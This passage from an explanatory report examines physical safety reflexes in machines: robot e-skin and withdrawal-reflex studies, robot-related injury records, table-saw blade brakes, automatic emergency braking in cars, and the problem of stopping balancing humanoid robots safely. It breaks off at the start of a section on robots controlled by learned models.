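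Newer designs move the decision into the skin. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* describes neuromorphic components, meaning circuits that imitate the way nerves process signals. They process pain signals next to the sensors and trigger an escape movement in a robot arm. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes another arm, which has a heat sensor that generates a voltage. If the voltage passes a threshold, a motor carries out a preset movement.

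In December 2025, a team led by Yu Xinge published a neuromorphic skin for humanoids in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) explains that intense or persistent pressure triggers a protective reaction without central processing, to prevent damage. According to the technology columnist Kurt Knutsson, ordinary touches go to the robot's main processor as a series of electrical spikes, while a force above a preset threshold produces a stronger spike that goes straight to the motors.

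This direct path saves time and still works if the main processor is busy. But the processor can't choose a different reaction before the arm moves, even if a camera has detected someone standing behind it. The skin would be safer near people if the spike triggered a reaction that is acceptable in most contexts, such as going limp, and left any larger movement to the processor.

The skin also checks itself for damage. According to Knutsson, it sends a small pulse every 75 to 150 seconds, and the pulses stop if something cuts the skin. The patches are held on by magnets, so the owner can then replace the damaged one within seconds. This works well for repairs but is slow for a safety reflex, because if damage occurs just after a pulse, the robot may not detect the missing signal for up to two and a half minutes. In a typical factory safety circuit, a broken cable stops the robot at once.

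The researchers still want the skin to distinguish several touches at once. This matters for clamping, because a trapped person may be touching the robot with both hands, or with a hand and a shoulder.

### What people thought of three withdrawals

A robot that pulls away may startle the person it has touched. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) compared people's opinions of three withdrawal reflexes. They covered a UR10e, a six-jointed industrial arm, with ten air-filled pads of the Airskin type. Factories normally use these pads to stop a robot, but the researchers used the pressure measured in each pad to control the arm's withdrawal.

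The uniform reflex always turned four joints by the same amounts, whichever pad someone touched. The second reflex, modelled on human reflexes, used different joints depending on which pad was touched and moved further when the pressure was higher. The third moved the touched pad directly away from the contact for half a second, and also responded to pressure.

For the two reflexes that responded to pressure, the researchers converted the pressure into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. Below 6 hectopascals the arm didn't react. The gain rose to 0.35 at 12 hectopascals and to 1 at 20. The 0.35 comes from an experiment on people, in which the elbow bent by about 2.3 degrees after a strong shock and 6.5 degrees after a stronger one. The researchers chose the pressures by testing them on this robot and don't equate them with human pain thresholds.

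Fifteen people aged 20 to 51 then played a game with the arm. The arm traced a figure of eight while they used one finger to touch whichever pad had turned red, pressing as hard or as lightly as they liked. Everyone tried all three reflexes for about five minutes each, with at least ten touches, and the order varied between groups of five. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires and chose their favourites.

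The uniform reflex did surprisingly well for a baseline. It came first for feeling safest, by seven votes, and people said its movement was easy to learn, which made it feel safer. It also came first for naturalness, by two votes, and for human likeness, by one. The straight withdrawal won by one vote as the most appropriate reaction to touch. The reflex modelled on people did not come first in any category.

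The large lead in the vote is decent evidence that people like a predictable robot. But the three reflexes scored almost the same on the separate questionnaire scale for perceived safety, and with 15 people, a lead of one or two votes means very little. The participants also started each contact themselves, so they knew a reaction was coming. Someone the robot hits from behind might judge the same movement very differently.

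Babayeva and colleagues found that the uniform reflex could move the touched pad towards the person in some postures. So could the one modelled on human reflexes, and some participants complained that part of the arm came towards them. Only the straight withdrawal always moved the touched pad away. The reflex that people felt safest with could therefore press harder on a trapped hand.

The uniform reflex also makes a very large movement, turning the elbow by up to 73 degrees. With a 60 cm forearm, that turn alone swings the wrist through an arc of about 76 cm. Vorndamme and colleagues allowed only 10 cm of movement after a contact in their pick-and-place tests, to make second collisions less likely. Such a large movement would be even harder for a robot that has to keep its balance.

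The skin was also slow, taking about 25 readings a second. A reading could therefore be 40 ms late, and an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 1 cm in that time. This rate was fast enough for a game in which people tapped the arm with a finger, but 40 ms is a long time if the arm is pressing someone's hand against a table.

### Damage to a robot and injury to a person

None of these pain signals uses a threshold derived from human injury. Kuehn and Haddadin wanted to protect the robot, and the City University of Hong Kong team also presents its reflex as a way to prevent damage. Babayeva and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the arm reacted sensibly to a finger. Any of these thresholds might also be safe for people, but only tests against human force and pressure limits could show that.

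Suppose a robot's cover cracks at 400 newtons, so its designer sets the reflex to trigger at 300. The robot could then trap a hand with a steady 200 newtons, well above the 140-newton limit, without reacting. If the robot instead has a delicate fingertip that breaks at 20 newtons, a reflex set to protect it will probably trigger long before a blunt contact hurts anyone. This protects people by accident, but it also causes more false stops. An owner who later fits a tougher fingertip might raise the threshold and remove that protection without realising it.

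A force threshold on the robot's skin, however low, may not protect people from a sharp tool. Vorndamme and colleagues note that a sliding edge can cut human skin at very small forces. A robot holding a knife could injure someone badly without its own skin detecting anything, because the contact is at the blade. To prevent this, the designer has to limit how the robot moves the knife near people or keep it from carrying one there.

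Protecting a robot and protecting people may require opposite movements, even if the robot has a separate force threshold for each and reacts as soon as the force reaches the lower one. If the robot's arm touches a hot stove while a child is standing behind the arm, a reflex that protects the arm will pull it back into the child.

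## What injury records show about automatic stops

Most of the reflexes described so far acted on test devices or on volunteers who knew a robot might touch them, whereas injury records cover people who were doing their jobs. The records for robots are patchy, but table saws and cars also have safety reflexes, and there is more data on the injuries those reflexes are meant to prevent.

### Deaths around robots

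Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and then read each match. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. The robot was stationary in 34 cases and mobile in 7. In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot hit or trapped the person while moving under its own power.

At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. Seventeen of those 24 records describe the job, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true number of maintenance deaths is probably higher, because early records were short. Maintenance appears in the records of 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that.

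A switch on the gate doesn't protect someone who is already inside the fence when the robot starts. In one case Layne describes, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed them. In another, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck and killed a worker. Both robots still had power, and lockout, which means switching off the power and locking the switch, would probably have prevented both deaths.

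A reflex that works only in normal operation could therefore have prevented at most 17 of the 41 deaths. It is unknown how many deaths involved a disabled safeguard, because only 10 records mention a cage, cell or light curtain. A contact reflex in the arm could stay active during maintenance, but most of these deaths seem to have involved traditional industrial robots. In the simulations of a trapped head, braking after contact came too late to make heavy robots safe at 2 metres per second.

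Contact detection might still have helped in some cases. After a robot arm struck a worker at a US car plant in 1979, it kept working, and nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a 1984 case in which a hydraulic robot pinned an operator with 15 years' experience against a "safety pole". Stopping alone would have left the operator trapped.

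A stopped robot can also look safer than it is. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) lists five reasons why a robot may stand still, including a fault, a finished job and a program waiting for a signal. Even experienced operators have trouble telling them apart. In an experiment cited in the paper, volunteers judged it completely safe to reach under a robot's arm during a pause of three or four seconds. An automatic stop that leaves the power on can therefore lead someone to move into a dangerous position.

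### Injuries without exposure figures

Calculating the risk from these deaths would require knowing how many robots were running and how long people spent near them. The number of deaths hardly changed over the period, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests the risk per robot fell, but the worldwide figure is a poor substitute for hours worked near robots in the United States. Layne also thinks the keyword search missed some deaths.

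Helander and Karwan cite a rare figure for accidents per robot-year, from Sweden in the 1970s, where 270 robots caused 15 accidents in two and a half years, or one per 45 robot-years. Industrial presses, previously considered the most hazardous industrial machines, had one accident per 50 machine-years. With only 15 robot accidents, the true robot rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 27 to one per 80 robot-years, so the comparison doesn't show which machine was more dangerous.

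*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of records, with 1,076 injury claims. Of these, 85 per cent involved only medical care or at most a week off work. An object or piece of equipment struck the worker in 301 claims and caught or squeezed them in 144, so an automatic stop could have affected at most about 41 per cent of the total. Many of the others were strains and falls, and in at least 202 claims the robot had no power.

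The study classes three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative", but force-limited arms didn't necessarily cause the injuries. The category covers applications such as welding and assembly, and the claims start five years before ISO's standard first allowed people to work beside a moving robot.

Claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible. But the data don't include how many people worked near robots each year, and the period ends in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories. Large firms in Ohio can also insure themselves, so some of the biggest robot users may be missing from the data.

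### Saws that stop at a touch

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a table. The American company SawStop sells one whose blade stops when it touches skin. Its electronics put a weak electrical signal on the blade. The human body conducts electricity and stores charge much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal sharply. The electronics then melt a thin wire that holds back a spring, and the spring drives an aluminium block into the blade's teeth. The blade stops within about 5 milliseconds and drops below the table.

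*Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposal by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, would have required this kind of protection on all new table saws. It would have limited the cut to 3.5 mm when a test probe approached the blade at 1 metre per second. At that speed, a finger moves 3.5 mm in 3.5 milliseconds. A blade that takes slightly longer to stop can still pass, because it cuts less as it slows and drops away. But if the saw jerks a piece of wood and pulls a hand in at 3 metres per second, the hand moves 15 mm in 5 milliseconds, and the cut could be much deeper.

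The CPSC estimated that US emergency departments treated 26,500 blade injuries in 2017, including 2,800 amputations. The industry's voluntary standard had required better blade guards since 2010, yet injuries hadn't fallen. This is good evidence that guards alone weren't enough, probably in part because users can take them off.

The evidence for the brake itself is less direct. The CPSC forecast that its rule would prevent or reduce about 49,000 medically treated injuries a year, but that figure doesn't come from counting injuries on saws that already had the brake. SawStop also had an interest in the result, since people associated with the company had petitioned for a rule in 2003. In October 2023 a CPSC commissioner questioned staff about their analysis of SawStop's data and about injuries associated with the technology. The way the brake works makes a large benefit very likely, but the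 exact size of that benefit is uncertain.

The rule never took effect. In August 2025 the CPSC announced that it would drop several rules that "fail to advance safety", according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. It formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September. The CPSC's stated reason is hard to reconcile with its forecast from two years earlier.

The objection about competition was stronger. The Federal Trade Commission argued that the rule would force manufacturers to use one company's technology, as Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'* reports. In 2017 a US trade agency had barred Bosch from importing a rival saw because it infringed two SawStop patents. SawStop had offered to give up a key patent once a rule took effect, according to Industry Today, but other patents could still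 have caused disputes.

### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or both to detect a likely collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react. The best evidence on AEB comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety agency NHTSA. The partnership's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

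PARTS didn't know how far each car had travelled, so it compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. If cars with AEB hit the vehicle in front 51 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, AEB has reduced these crashes by 49 per cent.

| Crashes | Reduction with AEB |
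|---|---|
| All rear-end crashes | 49.1% |
| Rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% |
| Rear-end crashes with serious or fatal injury | 41.8% |
| Frontal crashes that injure pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle | 8.5% |

The last row is for systems designed to detect pedestrians. The sample is large enough to leave little doubt about the rear-end result, but the method assumes that AEB doesn't affect how often other vehicles hit the car from behind. If sudden braking made such crashes 5 per cent more likely, the true reduction in the first row would be about 47 per cent. Carmakers supplied the equipment data and helped direct the study, although the non-profit MITRE did the analysis. PARTS also couldn't determine whether a driver had switched AEB off, which probably makes a working system look less effective than it is.

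PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with AEB made up a larger than average share of rear-end crashes on curves, on wintry roads and with older drivers. AEB may have prevented fewer crashes in these cases, but the larger share doesn't mean that AEB caused them.

An earlier estimate for pedestrians was much higher. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from IIHS, which car insurers fund, put the reduction at 27 per cent. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters, which may explain part of the difference. IIHS found no benefit on unlit roads at night.

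Performance in the dark has since improved, at least on test tracks. In 2025 the American motoring organisation AAA drove recent models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road. WLAQ's *AAA Study*, a copy of AAA's press release, reports that the cars avoided it at night in 60 per cent of tests, up from none in 2019. High-visibility clothing sometimes helped and sometimes made the system fail to detect the dummy. By day, the cars avoided a dummy in the same clothing 95 per cent of the time.

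AEB can also brake when nothing is in the way. Truck drivers have complained of braking triggered by bridge shadows and by guardrails on curves, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. In 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints, some about trucks that came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026. A single false stop at motorway speed can be fatal, though the 18 complaints don't show how often false stops happen.

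A May 2024 NHTSA rule requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The agency expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Carmakers challenged the rule in court, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. Its tests had shown that 2025 models didn't reliably avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts the change (Jacob, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until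 2031*, 2026).

### Signal, energy and standstill

How well a safety reflex works depends largely on how clear the danger signal is, how much energy the machine must lose to stop and whether it is safe for the machine to stand still. The table compares typical cases, using a 0.9 kg blade at 4,000 turns a minute, a 1,500 kg car and the effective masses of the two arms from the earlier crash tests.

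| Machine | Danger signal | Energy of motion | Is standstill safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table saw | Skin on the blade | About 600 J | Yes |
| Car behind another car, 100 km/h | Large vehicle in the same lane | About 580,000 J | Usually, unless traffic is close behind |
| Car approaching a pedestrian, 40 km/h | Small figure, sometimes hidden or in the dark | About 93,000 J | Usually |
| DLR arm, 0.5 m/s | Unexpected torque in the joints | 0.5 J | Not if it has trapped someone |
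| KUKA KR500, 0.5 m/s | Usually none on contact | About 230 J | Not if it has trapped someone |
| 200 kg delivery robot, 1 m/s | Legs or an object in the scanner's view | 100 J | Usually, unless it has trapped someone |

The saw has the clearest signal because its blade never needs to touch skin. Wet wood or metal can trigger the brake by mistake, which destroys a brake cartridge and often a blade but hurts nobody. A robot arm's signal is less clear because the arm also touches boxes and tools all day. Electrical sensing could help robot arms too. Felder, a maker of woodworking machines, sells a saw that uses an electric field to detect a hand before it reaches the blade.

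A robot arm with such a field would need to detect the hand from further away because it stops more slowly. The DLR arm needs about 5 cm to stop from 0.5 metres per second, so a field reaching 10 cm would leave some room for a hand that is also moving. The field would also have to avoid reacting to every metal part in the workspace.

The light arm has less than a thousandth of the saw blade's energy, yet it takes longer to stop. The arm has to stop without damaging its gears so that it can work again, while the saw can ruin its blade. A brake as abrupt as the saw's would be impractical on a large robot. Stopping the KR500's effective mass from 0.5 metres per second in 5 milliseconds would take an average force of about 187,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 19 tonnes.

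Cars have far more energy to lose, but AEB usually starts braking before contact, and even a partial reduction in speed helps because halving the speed removes three-quarters of the energy. Pedestrians, however, may be detected too late for the car to stop. Suppose someone walking at 1.4 metres per second becomes visible 1.5 m to the side of a car's path. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops just in time from 40 km/h. From 60 km/h, it hits the person at about 31 km/h.

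Mobile robots also have to stop for people who appear suddenly, but their low speed makes this much easier. The delivery robot in the hospital corridor needed only 0.6 metres to react and stop from 1 metre per second. If its sensors detect people reliably, it should avoid hitting them much better than a car does, though the injury records include too few mobile robots to confirm this.

Injury records show where a forward-facing sensor would be of little use. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 severe accidents in US reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly cut off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots, involved in 23 of the accidents, mostly broke legs and feet. In one of the Ohio claims, an employee reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel rolled over their hand.

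## Humanoid robots that may fall when stopped

A robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright, unlike a table saw, a car or most robot arms, which can stand still without it. If a safety system cuts the robot's power, its legs give way and it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Walking at 1 metre per second, it has about 65 joules of energy of motion. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases about 1,100 joules, nearly twice the energy of the spinning saw blade. Cutting the power would therefore release far more energy than the stop removes. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second, and it could hit anyone within 1.8 m in the direction of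 the fall.

### Why standing still takes control

A simple model treats the robot as a single mass on top of a weightless leg, like an upside-down pendulum. For small movements, the mass accelerates sideways at

ẍ = (g/h)(x − p)

where x is the horizontal position of the mass, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. The point p is where the floor's upward push acts on the foot. If the mass is even slightly ahead of p, it accelerates forward, which takes it further ahead and makes it accelerate more.

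Suppose the mass is 0.9 m high and starts at rest, 1 cm ahead of an unpowered ankle. It is 1.5 cm ahead after 0.3 seconds, 3.7 cm after 0.6 seconds and almost 10 cm after 0.9 seconds. A real robot would probably fall sooner, because its knees would fold too.

A powered robot stays up by moving p. When it presses down with its toes, p shifts ahead of the mass and pushes it back. But p can't move beyond the edge of the foot, so there is a limit to what the ankle can correct. Whether the robot can stop without taking a step depends on its capture point:

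ξ = x + v√(h/g)

Here v is the forward speed of the mass. If ξ is within the area of the feet, the robot can stop without taking a step. At 0.3 metres per second, ξ is 9 cm ahead of the mass, which may still be above the foot. At 1 metre per second it is 30 cm ahead, and the robot has to step forward to avoid falling.

Delays make this worse. If ξ is 5 cm ahead of p and the controller freezes, the gap grows to 7 cm in a tenth of a second and to more than 13 cm in three tenths. Brakes that lock every joint would make the robot rigid, and it would stay up only if ξ were above the feet when the brakes closed.

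### A safety stop with the power on

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a humanoid without cutting its power. They work for Siemens, which makes much of the equipment they used. Their robot, a Unitree G1, carried a small cube between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 m space. A conveyor closed off most of the edge, and the open side had a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts it.

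The curtain and an emergency stop button send signals to a safety controller, an industrial computer built for functional safety. The safety controller sends a wireless message to the robot, where software makes the walking controller halt the robot and keep it standing. The robot also halts if the messages stop arriving. It can't resume until someone has cleared the opening and confirmed the restart.

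| Step | Delay | Can existing standards assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an interruption | 11 ms | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 ms | Yes |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15 to 40 ms | Yes |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Yes |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5 to 20 ms | No |
| Robot comes to a balanced halt | 300 to 1,000 ms | No |

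The study gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which is the sum of the longest delays if the wireless message takes 39 ms. If the message takes the full 192 ms, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds.

A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.8 m in 1.1 seconds. The light curtain would have to be at least that far from the nearest place the robot can reach, which is more than the 1.5 m depth of the whole workspace. If the robot can walk towards the curtain while it is stopping, the distance must be greater still. A faster curtain would barely help, since the curtain accounts for only 11 ms of the 1.1 seconds.

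A humanoid robot can't simply stop more abruptly, because that can itself knock it over. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but in mid-step it first has to put the raised foot down in the right place.

The published trials cover only lost communication. Ding and colleagues interrupted the link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds all 12 times. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22 per cent. The group also planned trials in which something breaks the light curtain while the robot is walking or handling the cube, but left the reliability results to a later study.

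### The fail-passive gap

Machine safety standards usually assume that a machine is safe once it has no power. But a stopped humanoid that has to balance is safe only while its sensors, computer and motors keep working. The group calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

Siemens publishes an example of an emergency stop for ordinary machines in which two switches cut the power. Together, the switches fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours, and the whole system, from button to switches, about once in 15,000 years of operation. In the humanoid's system, the robot's own computer and its balance controller take the place of the switches. Neither is safety-rated, and nobody has established how often they fail. The robot also had a laser-based obstacle stop, which the group left out of the safety case for the same reason.

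If a humanoid falls in one of every 1,000 stops and people break the light curtain ten times a day, it will fall about once every 100 days, even if the curtain and the safety controller never fail. False stops are therefore more serious for a humanoid than for a fixed arm, because each one could make it fall.

### A reflex on the joints that keep the robot up

A halt command leaves the balance controller controlling the joints, whereas a touch reflex moves them directly. On a fixed arm, a reflex can briefly replace the normal controller because the arm's base holds it up. Wang and colleagues couldn't do that with their humanoid because its learned policy has to keep it balanced throughout the reflex. They also couldn't split the joints between the reflex and the policy, because even pulling back a hand can require the whole body to move.

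In ReflexArc, the reflex and the trained policy command the same joints at once, so the policy can interfere with a protective jerk. Developers usually train such policies with random disturbances so that the robot learns to return to its planned movement after a push.

The group solves this by hiding the reflex from the policy. Suppose an elbow is bent by 40 degrees and the reflex bends it by another 20. The software subtracts the 20 degrees before passing the joint angle on, so the policy still receives 40 degrees. If the policy then outputs 42 degrees, the software adds the 20 back and sends 62 to the motor. Without this correction, the policy would receive 60 degrees and command the elbow to straighten.

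Subtracting the angles isn't quite enough, because the jerk also changes how the rest of the robot moves. During training, Wang's group compared the policy's commands with those it would have given without a reflex, and penalised the difference. The policy also gets separate inputs for where the contact is and which reflex is running.

The robot practised with reflexes in simulated collisions and learned to keep its balance after a jerk, then walk away from the contact over the next few seconds. Recordings of people stepping in different directions kept it from twisting on the spot or dragging its feet.

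The group then left out one part of the training at a time. The table shows the results. "Survived" presumably means the robot didn't fall.

| Version | Survived | Impulse in the first 0.1 s | At least 1.5 m away after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 99.2% | 3.42 Ns | 63.0% |
| No practice with reflexes | 82.0% | 4.34 Ns | 8.9% |
| Reflex not hidden from the policy | 99.2% | 4.22 Ns | 57.3% |
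| No training for the retreat | 77.3% | 3.63 Ns | 6.8% |

Hiding the reflex made the contact gentler but did not affect survival, which depended most on the training for the retreat. Without that training, the reflex still pulled the struck part away, but the robot failed to survive almost a quarter of the trials. A reflex that works well at the point of contact can therefore create a new danger for people nearby.

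Even the complete system failed in about 1 trial in 125. If people bumped into a heavy humanoid ten times a day and it fell at that rate, it would fall about every 12 days. The rate could be much lower in ordinary work, because these trials involved hazardous contacts, but nobody has measured it.

The group reports that the reflex worked consistently on the real robot in more than ten movement tasks, including collisions with people and other robots in motion. They also added it to a general-purpose controller without retraining. The robot still reacted sensibly but much more slowly, because that controller smooths out sudden changes.

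Stepping over an obstacle is sometimes a better reaction than pulling back. A person whose foot hits a threshold lifts the foot and steps over. Wang's group trained the robot to do the same without vision, using only the touch sensors on its feet, and it stepped over a threshold and climbed a step. When the group left out the human recordings, the robot never succeeded at either task.

The retreat is also a risk near people. The reflex chooses its posture from the robot's own joint and motion sensors, which don't detect a person behind the robot. This humanoid often walks more than 1.5 m after a contact, while Vorndamme and colleagues allowed a fixed arm only 10 cm.

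### Falling on purpose

Once a fall is inevitable, the robot no longer needs to keep its balance, so a reflex can take over completely. Wang and colleagues give the example of SafeFall, a 2025 system in which a separate protective policy takes control from the normal one at that point. This avoids the interference problem because only one controller is active.

A stiff robot 1.81 m tall that starts from rest at a lean of 10 degrees takes about a second to reach the floor. In that time, it could bend its knees or put out its arms, and a person in the way could step aside if they notice the fall and have room.

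Most work on humanoid falls aims to protect the robot. Ding and colleagues cite a 2002 study that borrowed the term *ukemi*, the art of falling safely in judo, for movements that minimise damage to a falling humanoid. Such movements may endanger someone nearby, for example if the robot reaches out to break its fall and knocks them down. To protect people, the robot would have to fall straight down or towards empty floor, and falling towards empty floor requires it to detect where people are.

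### Sitting down when someone approaches

Agility tries to lower its Digit 5 robot before anything goes wrong. The robot uses cameras and other sensors to detect people. If someone comes close, a separate safety controller can make it move around them, stop or sit down. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* adds that it can sit with its motors switched off.

Having the robot sit down before its power is cut is a promising answer to the fail-passive gap. If it can rest on the floor without power, it has a safe state much like that of a fixed arm. But it needs power and a working balance controller to get there. If sitting down took 2 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot would have to detect them from more than 3.2 metres away. It could also come down on someone's foot or on a child crouching beside it.

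The public evidence is mainly the company's own descriptions. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. The video shows that the robot can do this, but not how often it fails to detect someone or falls on the way down.

Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Those hours are useful evidence about reliability, but they don't show how safe the robot is among people, because earlier Digits worked behind barriers. Agility was also preparing to go public when it unveiled Digit 5, which gave it a reason to present the design favourably.

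Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company once gave Digit an external safety controller, and that the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. The company describes this as a new risk that it hadn't accounted for. It later put a safety controller on board and made Digit come to a controlled stop before the power goes off. The heise online article *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* also describes an emergency stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling.

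These falls are unusually useful because the maker has said what caused them. A video of a humanoid collapsing or hitting someone rarely shows whether the cause was the software, a motor, a remote operator or a person who pushed it. The injury records covered so far end in 2022 at the latest, before Agility's 2023 deployment at Amazon, so they can't show how often falling humanoids hurt workers.

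### Wheels instead of legs

A four-wheeled base avoids most of the problem because it stays upright without power as long as the robot's centre of mass is above the area between the wheels. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar wheeled machines.

Wheels also allow harder braking. A robot starts to tip forward if it brakes at more than

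a = gd/h

where d is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to its front wheels or toes. With d at 0.3 m and h at 0.6 m, a wheeled robot can brake at up to 4.9 metres per second squared if its tyres grip. A humanoid with toes 0.1 m ahead of a centre of mass 0.9 m high can manage only about 1.1 before it has to take a step.

A load can greatly reduce this advantage. If the wheeled robot weighs 60 kg and holds a 20 kg box 0.7 m in front of its centre of mass and 1 m above the floor, it starts to tip forward when it brakes at about 1.8 metres per second squared. A safety stop designed for the empty robot could tip it onto a person in front. A robot that balances on only two wheels also falls without power, just as a walking robot does. For factories with flat floors, a wide four-wheeled base still seems safer, though it can't climb stairs.

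### Cameras outside the robot

A humanoid that needs a second to stop has to detect people early. If a shelf hides someone until they are 1 metre from the robot's path, and they are moving at 1.6 metres per second, they reach the path in about 0.6 seconds, before the Siemens group's robot could reliably stop. If a camera on the wall detects them 3 metres away, the robot has 1.9 seconds to stop.

The chipmaker Nvidia offers a design for this. In June, it announced Halos for Robotics as a complete safety system, with a computer for the robot, a connection for its sensors and safety software (NVIDIA, 2026). The "Outside-In Safety Blueprint" adds cameras around the worksite. eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* explains that the cameras can cover blind corners or the inside of a trailer, so the robot can adjust its speed in advance.

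Outside cameras also provide redundancy, as long as they don't share the robot's software or blind spots. If the wireless link fails, the robot should slow down as if someone might be behind every shelf, and it must not fall over as the earlier Digit did.

So far, the case for Halos rests on its design and the companies' claims. According to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026), the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland is inspecting the main parts for "certification readiness", a step short of certification. Another testing body, TÜV SÜD, has certified the core software to ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles. That certification is some evidence of the software's quality, but not that a humanoid can stop without falling.

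Agility uses Nvidia's computer in Digit 5 to detect people. For sites with many robots, it has also added equipment from FORT Robotics, including a portable stop button and systems that give the robots information from beyond their own sensors (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

### The standard planned for 2028

No published ISO standard covers the safety of balancing robots in industry. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the driverless truck standard excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the service robot standard doesn't apply to industrial sites.

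In mid-2026, ISO listed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft, which experts were still reviewing. It covers legged or wheeled industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It does not cover robots in homes or public places. It also excludes robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control, although they can fall on someone just as easily.

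More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on an ISO safety standard for humanoid robots, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, named falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the standard has to address. She expects it to be published around May 2028. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into a workplace.

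Agility expects Digit 5 to be generally available by the end of 2027, including in the European Union, where the new machinery regulation will already apply. If both schedules hold, the first customers will have the robot several months before the standard exists. Until then, they will have to use Agility's safety case, and any outside assessment of it, to judge whether the 129 kg robot can reliably sit down when someone approaches.

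## Safety reflexes for robots run by learned models

A factory robot usually runs a program that an engineer wrote and tested. Several companies now build robots that take a spoken request, such as putting a watering can on a shelf, and use learned models to work out how to carry it out. Nobody can list in advance every movement such a robot might make, so the designer of its safety reflexes doesn't know which movements the reflexes will have to interrupt.

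### Three speeds of control

In a typical design, a large model trained on images and text interprets the request and chooses the next step. A learned policy turns that step into movements, and a faster controller drives the motors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes this design in the company's humanoid. The rate for the slowest layer comes from Figure's *Helix*, which describes an earlier version.

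| Layer | Work | Updates per second | Travel between updates at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the request, and orders the steps | 7 to 9 in the original Helix | 11 to 14 cm |
| System 1 | Turns sensor data into target positions for the joints | 200 | 5 mm |
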